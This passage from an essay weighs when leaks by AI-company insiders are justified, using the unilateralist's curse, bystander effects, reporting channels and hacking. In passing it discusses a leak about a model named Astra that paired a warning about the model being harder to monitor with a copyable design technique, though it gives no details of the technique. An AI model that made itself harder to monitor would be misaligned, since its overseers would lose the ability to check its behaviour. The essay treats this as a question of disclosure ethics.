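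The report on Astra's design is much harder to judge, because it combined a warning about monitoring with a technique that competitors could copy. Nobody has publicly identified the source, so outsiders don't know whether that person had tried a formal channel.

The warning and the technique need separate justifications, because a source could have given the warning alone. Saunders similarly distinguishes trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. He would let employees discuss the latter openly, but reveal a trade secret only under the fourth principle, after other processes had failed and if the concern required it. The source could have given the technique in confidence to a regulator or an approved evaluator.

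The timing also weakens the case for the leak. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI released Astra within days and described the model as harder to monitor in its own documentation. The public would have learned of the main danger soon anyway, so the leak mainly added the technique. The source may not have known this, and it would be unfair to blame them for not predicting it. But a source who could have asked whether the company planned to publish the warning should have asked.

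Delmas considers a comparable failure of care by Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks diplomatic cables naming people who had spoken to American officials in confidence. Delmas concludes that this may stain the justification for the leak without destroying it, because the public benefit was so great. A source who disclosed the Astra technique could make the same argument, but would have a much smaller benefit to weigh against the harm.

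### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who sincerely apply these tests will sometimes get them wrong, and one mistake is enough to make a secret public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the risk grows with the number of people who could act alone. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act beneficial, and their errors are independent, then

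chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that publishing a certain file would do more harm than good, and that each of the hundred insiders who have it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help. The chance that all of them keep it secret is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one discloses it is about 87%. With ten insiders, the chance of disclosure would be about 18%.

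Nobody in this example is selfish or unusually careless. The result resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also starts from the winner's curse.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the insiders forming their opinions independently. If all hundred relied on the same memo, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a disclosure could stay close to 2%.

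Bostrom and colleagues give a real example that resembles a leaked model design. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. They accepted that publishing it might help other countries build the bomb.

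The proposed remedy for the unilateralist's curse is a *principle of conformity*, which asks people who could each disclose the information to make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information first. They can each estimate the disclosure's value on the assumption that they are the most optimistic of everyone able to make it. Or they can defer to a vote, a law or an institution, even if they privately disagree with it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that whether a group is subject to the curse depends on how its members reason.

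Insiders at an AI company would struggle to hold a vote, because asking a hundred colleagues about a secret file could spread the secret or alert management. Psst's Safe is a partial substitute that lets an insider wait for others with similar concerns. In the illustration, requiring two people to agree independently would cut the chance of a harmful disclosure from 87% to about 60%, and requiring three to about 32%.

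### Silence by everyone

The opposite mistake is for everyone to keep quiet about something the public needs to know. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak, so he would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them. The result might change if the vote included the many outsiders affected by the war. They also accept that more conformity could make matters worse if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

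The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that pressures against acting alone are strong almost everywhere. It lists conformity, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from lost promotions to prison. Insiders at AI companies face several of these, and many also own shares that could lose value in a scandal. The mathematical model of the unilateralist's curse leaves these pressures out because it assumes that everybody acts for the common good.

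In a hypothetical case, a hundred insiders could disclose information whose publication would do more good than harm. Each has a 60% chance of recognising this, but only one in a hundred of those who do would risk their career to disclose it. Each insider therefore has a 0.6% chance of disclosing, and the chance that at least one does is about 45%. If a few well-publicised dismissals reduced the willing share to one in five hundred, that chance would fall to about 11%.

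Shared responsibility adds to the problem because each person can assume that someone better placed will speak. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of reporting, at least one would do so about 84% of the time. Shared responsibility alone may therefore not silence a whole group, but it becomes more dangerous when people could also lose their jobs for speaking.

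Boot argues in *The feasibility of a public interest defense for whistleblowing* that when nobody defines "the public interest", many potential whistleblowers stay silent out of caution.

An insider should be careful about what she infers from her colleagues' silence. If they have said nothing because they are afraid, she has learned very little about whether publication would help. She would have a strong reason to doubt herself if ninety-nine people had examined a file and explained why publishing it would be dangerous.

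The unilateralist's curse matters most for technical details, which nobody can take back once they are public. A mistaken warning that a company has stopped monitoring its tests does less lasting damage, because the company can correct it by releasing the logs. An insider should want much wider agreement before disclosing a model design than before disclosing a missed safety check.

### When there is no time to try a channel

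Taken literally, De George's rule would require an engineer to go to the board even if the board could not meet until after the danger had passed. Delmas's exception for useless channels is more reasonable, but a whistleblower needs evidence that the channels are useless. Her example is Edward Snowden, who disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) without first going up the chain of command. Four NSA whistleblowers had already tried lawful routes. One, Thomas Drake, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. Delmas thinks Snowden had solid reasons to expect arrest before he could warn anyone.

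An AI employee will rarely have such complete evidence. A colleague of the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring would have good reason to expect the same executives to ignore her, but she would have no evidence about how the board or the California Attorney General would respond.

Urgency can justify giving formal channels less time to respond, even when it doesn't justify skipping them. Suppose the engineer learns on Monday that her company will publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday. She could write to the board and the Attorney General that day, ask for an answer by Wednesday night, and call a reporter on Thursday if nobody has acted. If she waited 30 days, as in Saunders's example, the weights would have been public for almost four weeks. If the company were only adding the model to a chatbot that it could switch off, she would have less reason to hurry.

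A person with safety information can skip the formal reporting channels if using them would make the danger worse, for example because whoever receives the report would destroy the logs. A low chance of success isn't enough reason to skip them when trying would take only an email and two days she can spare.

### Whether a hack can be justified

Most of these tests cannot justify breaking into a company's computers. De George wrote for employees, and an outsider has no superiors to tell or internal channels to exhaust. Davis's duty applies to voluntary members of an organisation who contribute to its wrongs through their work, which a hacker does not do.

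Delmas leaves more room, since her account covers outsiders and the theft of documents. Her examples of anonymous whistleblowing include activists who burgled an FBI office in 1971 and stole files revealing that the FBI was spying on dissident groups. She does not check the burglary against each condition, but most people who value what it revealed would hesitate to call it simply wrong.

But the burglars could not have been sure what they would find, and a good discovery does not show that breaking in was justified. Likewise, a hacker usually can't know whether a developer's files contain evidence of a danger until he has read them, and by then he has entered the system and probably seen private messages. He may also have unknowingly left an opening for another intruder. A rule that allowed hacking on suspicion would extend the unilateralist's curse from a hundred insiders to everyone with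 the skill to break in.

A hack would be defensible only if the hacker already had specific evidence of a grave and imminent danger, had no lawful way to obtain or report the proof, and could take only that proof. These conditions tend to exclude one another because evidence that specific normally comes from an insider, who could disclose the proof herself with less harm to others, or from the company's public behaviour, which a regulator with power to demand documents could investigate. All three could conceivably be met if the insider had lost her access and every authority had refused to act, but none of the AI hacks publicly known by late 2026 came close to meeting them.
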